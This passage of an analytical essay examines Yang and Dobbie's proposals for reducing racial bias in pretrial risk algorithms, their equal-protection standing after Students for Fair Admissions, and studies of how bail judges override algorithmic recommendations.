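The loss of accuracy is negligible, but most of the gain over current practice is negligible too. Of 1,000 defendants, about 758 would be Black, and about 411 of them would be jailed under the model that excludes race, compared with about 406 under the colorblinding model, or roughly 1 percent fewer. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that both proposals "substantially reduce" the number of Black defendants detained. Excluding race had already achieved most of the improvement. At a release rate of 70 percent, a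 very slightly smaller share of Black defendants would be released under minorities-as-whites than under the ordinary race-blind model.

Yang and Dobbie also estimated that colorblinding would have led to 3,500 more Black defendants being released over the five years and 76 more failures to appear. Both totals look about twice as large as they should be. They match 0.92 and 0.02 percent of all 379,048 cases, but those percentages apply only to the released half. Using that half instead gives about 1,740 more Black defendants released and 38 more failures to appear.

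### Is the estimation step a racial classification?

Both proposals require the government to sort people by race at some point, and critics can object that the Equal Protection Clause restricts this. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who study discrimination by proxy, wrote that such a process "explicitly discriminates" by group membership to prevent the effects of discrimination.

Yang and Dobbie reply that the clause forbids treating individuals differently because of race, and that their formulas never do so. Two defendants with the same age, charge and record receive the same score. Yang and Dobbie also deny that every official use of race triggers strict scrutiny. Courts have let the police circulate a suspect's race and let the government collect data on race in the census, and the Supreme Court has said that awareness of race in drawing voting districts is not enough to trigger strict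 scrutiny. Finally, they appeal to another reading of the clause, the antisubordination principle, under which discrimination is wrong because it harms a disadvantaged group, and argue that using race to remove a disadvantage does no such harm.

The first reply is the strongest because it distinguishes these proposals from a racial preference. The comparison with the census is weaker because a census answer isn't used to make decisions about the person who gives it, while the estimation step sets weights that help determine who goes to jail. Minorities-as-whites also seems more open to challenge than colorblinding, since it excludes Black defendants' cases from the estimation because of their race.

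The claim that current tools violate the principles of equal protection has a further difficulty, because unintended proxy effects are lawful under existing doctrine. Yang and Dobbie are therefore asking courts to tolerate an explicit use of race to cure something that courts do not treat as a constitutional violation. They acknowledge that this requires "a fundamental rethinking" of the doctrine.

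Yang and Dobbie were more cautious about an alternative from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which would use race to make the best possible predictions and then set a different cutoff for each group. They liked this approach statistically because it can reach any chosen racial mix with greater accuracy, but they expected courts to see it as a quota. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court had ruled against New Haven, which threw out a promotion exam because no Black firefighter would have qualified for immediate promotion.

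Yang and Dobbie's defense depends on keeping race out of the prediction step, and their extension to machine learning may not do that. Talia Gillis had pointed out that some machine-learning methods select inputs automatically and may include race in one sample but drop it in another, which makes the correction unstable. Yang and Dobbie answered that designers could first remove the influence of race from each input, then use the adjusted inputs for both estimation and prediction. The standard method subtracts the average for the defendant's racial group. In the invented example, a record would count as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a Black defendant and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a white one. The formula would then require each defendant's race, and two people with identical records would get different scores. Estimating the weights from white defendants alone avoids this problem. Yang and Dobbie say that machine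 learning needs more work, and they did not test either proposal with it.

### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Court did not expressly overrule the cases that had allowed such programs, but *The Goose and the Gander*, a comment in the *Texas Law Review*, concludes that the Court effectively did.

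Yang and Dobbie had cited two of those cases, *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) and *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), as examples of racial classifications that survived strict scrutiny. The ruling most damages Oleson's argument for using race directly, which relied on *Grutter*. Yang and Dobbie mainly argue that strict scrutiny does not apply to the estimation step, and they did not base that argument on the admissions cases. If a court rejected it, they would now have a much harder time showing that their use of race survives strict scrutiny.

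The decision's reach beyond universities is uncertain. Asif and Roloff (2025), in *Standing on Stare Decisis After Students for Fair Admissions*, write that it binds only educational institutions but call the Court's approach "broad and unrestrained". *The Widening Effect of Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's statement that eliminating racial discrimination "means eliminating all of it". A court that read this statement as a ban on any official use of race would reject both proposals. But Yang and Dobbie could quote the same statement in their favor, since they argue that excluding race leaves some of its influence in the score.

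*Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard* explains that the decision still lets universities consider how race has shaped an applicant's experiences. That allowance is of little help here, because the estimation step uses racial categories and no information about anyone's experiences.

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that algorithms make unequal results easier to prove, because an investigator can run the same formula repeatedly and compare its outputs by race. This use of race is more modest than Yang and Dobbie's because it checks a formula without changing its weights. But Kim and Eisler see *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case, as obstacles to laws against unintended racial disparities. They also cite a June 2026 Justice Department memo in which the Trump administration indicated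 that it would stop pursuing claims based on such disparities, though a later administration could reverse it. If these laws weaken, agencies will have less legal reason to correct proxy effects, whatever the courts decide about the estimation step.

### Biased arrest data

Both proposals leave some racial gap in place. Yang and Dobbie call the gap that remains after removing the direct and proxy effects of race "by definition, not unwarranted". That claim is persuasive only if the data accurately reflect people's behavior, and arrest records may not.

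Suppose a Black man and a white man have committed the same offenses, but the police watched the Black man's neighborhood more closely and arrested him four times and the white man twice. A formula that counts arrests will give the Black man a higher score. Colorblinding corrects the weight on each arrest, and minorities-as-whites takes its weights from white defendants, whose records may be more accurate, but both methods still count all four of the Black man's arrests. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge the problem and say they know of no systematic way to solve it, for algorithms or for judges. They advise looking for inputs that are less affected by it.

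The outcome an algorithm predicts can also be biased. Rearrest, for example, depends partly on what the police do. Yang and Dobbie suggest that estimating the weights from white defendants could reduce this bias if the police arrest white people more nearly in proportion to their offending. They concede that neither of their proposals directly corrects a mismeasured outcome. In their main New York test, they avoid much of this problem by using missed court dates, which do not depend on a decision to arrest.

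When they repeated the simulation with rearrest as the outcome and half of the defendants released, minorities-as-whites raised the Black share of those released from 66.0 to 68.0 percent. This was the largest improvement over the race-blind model that either proposal achieved in any of their simulations. It is also the hardest to interpret, because arrest data alone cannot show whether the formula is correcting for biased policing or underestimating a real difference in risk.

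## Judges who overrule the algorithm

Yang and Dobbie's 2020 argument was about how to design a risk score, but a judge can still override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation. Courts have treated this freedom as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges keep discretion over how to use them.

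A judge who overrides the algorithm may know something important that it leaves out, or may bring back the errors that courts adopted it to prevent. Yang, Dobbie and Victoria Angelova, also of Harvard, studied which is more common in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They found that 90 percent of the bail judges in their sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. The result is the same in the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but the detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

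### The tool and the overrides

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, prior arrests, pending charges and probation status. It produces one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of rearrest, and judges see both on a scale of 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention if the rearrest score is 6, as it did in about 16 percent of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

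The written report that judges receive also includes information the tool ignores, such as the defendant's race, a description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless and any warning from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attends.

Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The recommendations still influenced judges, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

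### Comparing a judge with a formula

A judge who agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest may still override it because she tolerates less risk. Such an override reflects her preference and isn't evidence about her accuracy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. If a strict judge released only the 69.4 percent of defendants with the lowest scores, about 11.5 percent of those released would commit misconduct. The algorithm would have the same misconduct rate if it released that share, so the difference would be zero, however many recommendations she had overridden.

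The misconduct rate under the algorithm is hard to work out because judges jailed some defendants the algorithm would have released, and no one can observe what those defendants would have done. If we assume only that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

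Angelova and colleagues solve this with the method that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used in New York, which extends the trend among judges to a release rate of 100 percent. They apply it only to defendants whom the algorithm would release. To match a judge who releases 84.5 percent of defendants, the algorithm would release everyone with a detailed rearrest score of 18 or less out of 30, so they need the misconduct rate of everyone in that group.

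Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of this low-scoring group see misconduct from 15.0 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 14.4 percent. These numbers are invented, but the line through them reaches 13.8 percent at full release, which is the authors' actual estimate. If 16.2 percent of the people our judge released committed misconduct, then:

effect of her overrides = 16.2 − 13.8 = 2.4 percentage points

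Angelova and colleagues repeated the extrapolation for nine score cutoffs and joined the results into a line, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate. They then adjusted for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

The judge-assignment design in Yang's earlier bail studies requires judges to rank defendants in the same order. This method does not, and judges in this city appear to have ranked them differently. If all judges had agreed on who was riskiest and jailed those people first, lenient judges would have seen more misconduct among the people they released, but they did not. The earlier estimates therefore call for some caution.

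### How much worse than the algorithm?

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, at the judges' existing release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions would have prevented about 300 offenses a year. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped predict her performance in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between judges.

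Before the adjustment for chance, 76 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The adjustment raises this to 90 percent because it pulls noisy results toward the average, and the average judge did worse than the algorithm. The adjustment assumes that the true differences between judges follow a bell curve, but a method without that assumption gave 92 percent.

The authors also conclude that most judges' overrides are "no better than random". By their main estimate, 69 percent of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen the same number of people to release by lottery. This claim is much less secure, as Angelova and colleagues' own alternative estimates show:

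| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight trend line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Rearrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |

In felony cases, where a mistake is likely to cost the most, nearly all the judges beat the lottery. The main estimate also has an odd implication. Judges released 82.8 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. The authors estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if everyone had gone free. For both figures to hold, the misconduct rate of the people in jail would have had to be:

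(14.7 − 0.828 × 15.9) / 0.172 ≈ 9 percent

So the judges would have been jailing the safer defendants, even though the people they jailed had longer records and higher scores. The 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, and at the top of that range the rate for jailed defendants would be about 20 percent, so the average judge could have done better or worse than chance. The same doubt applies to the paper's suggestion that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. Even if the rate did fall, incidents would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

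### What the better judges do differently

To find out why some judges do better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. The high-skill group is much larger than the best 10 percent, which would be about six judges. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so many of its members probably did worse.

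The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the factors in its formula. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not reliably distinguish them, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Yang and her coauthors infer that high-skill and low-skill judges differ in how they use information the algorithm lacks. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. High-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while low-skill judges' were worse. Low-skill judges were also more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

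But a gap between a judge and a model can reflect anything the model misses. The extra details in the written reports, such as homelessness and the officer's warnings, explained none of the high-skill judges' advantage over the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes the small number of judges and treats the evidence on private information as suggestive.

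High-skill judges may also have changed what defendants did after release. They were 12.8 points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will appear good at predicting it even if she is only average.

The study also tested how judges react after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not detectably change among high-skill judges, though the difference between the groups narrowly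 missed the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.064). The drop was 10.0 points for nonwhite defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. This pattern fits the theory of stereotypes from the 2018 bias study better than it fits a careful reassessment of risk.

In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the low-skill judges gave more weight to race when deciding whether to set money bail, while the high-skill judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay. With so few respondents, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance.

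The evidence that the best judges are also fairer is weaker than Angelova and colleagues' abstract suggests. They measured the gap in release rates between white and nonwhite defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But when they used each judge's actual performance instead of dividing judges into two skill groups, the relationship between accuracy and fairness disappeared.

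The estimates are too imprecise to identify the best judges individually, so a court could not reserve overrides for them. Yang and her coauthors suggest giving the algorithm the information that skilled judges use, or teaching other judges which factors to consider. Teaching may be difficult, because correcting judges' beliefs about their own records did not change their decisions in a later experiment by Dobbie.

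### Elections and blame

Judges may also follow or depart from a recommendation because of how the decision will look. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined whether public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm better. They used 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced reelection in 2017. For each quarter around the election, they compared the change in release rates among those 17 judges with that among the other 38, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the judges alike.

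Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct rates barely changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that such elections do not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But the small change in misconduct is weak evidence that the extra detentions were useless. The algorithm recommended detention in only a fifth of cases, so even a real benefit would have had little effect on the overall rate.

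A judge can be publicly blamed for what a released defendant does, but nobody can see when a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. A recommendation can change how judges weigh that risk of blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright used a reform in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Kentucky judges already knew whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the legislature began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing the risk scores.

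On Kentucky's 24-point scale, 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. Albright compared defendants on either side of this line before and after the law, to cancel out the existing difference between the two categories. In the current version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for cases near the line, though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if something goes wrong.

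The reform also widened racial gaps. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess model this idea formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). They treat a recommendation as a default that is hard to reject, so it can change what a judge wants to do as well as what she believes. A designer who expects this might recommend release for low-risk defendants and make no recommendation for the rest, as Kentucky did. If judges follow advice mainly when they are unsure, the accuracy of the advice matters most in those cases.

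Fear of blame could also explain part of what Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found. A judge who has just seen a released defendant accused of murder may jail more people to avoid a similar headline, without changing her view of anyone's risk.

### What the score leaves out

The comparison assumes that a judge's only aim is to prevent misconduct. That is also her only legal aim in this city, so a judge who pursues other goals is failing at her legal task even if she predicts misconduct well. Angelova and colleagues checked whether other goals could explain the result by repeating the analysis for groups defined by defendants' race, age, education and severity of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. This doesn't rule out aims that vary within those groups, such as letting a parent stay with young children.

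The main measure of misconduct is also crude, because it counts a missed court date and a violent rearrest equally. Weighting each incident by its estimated cost to society hardly changed the result (91 percent), but no weighting can correct for biased arrests.

Elsewhere, judges may have wider aims. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how a sentencing tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from it, which spared some young defendants longer sentences. But they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges may need the power to override an algorithm when the data contain errors, the case is unusual or the algorithm lacks morally relevant information. A test of how accurately judges predict misconduct would not credit them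 for considering such information unless the information also predicted misconduct.

The results may not apply to courts that work differently. Judges who decide from a short report, before hearing from anyone, have little chance to learn what the algorithm missed. A longer hearing with a prepared defense lawyer might give judges better reasons to override, or just more irrelevant details to react to. On a related question, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, designed to measure how giving judges a score changes their decisions.

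According to Harvard Law School, Yang writes that the best approach may be for judges to use algorithms as one important tool, and she considers it critical to understand "how best to combine human and machine insights". Her study supports combining them mainly as a goal, because only a few judges in the city she examined improved on the algorithm, and releasing people by score alone would have led to less misconduct than the judges' decisions did on average.
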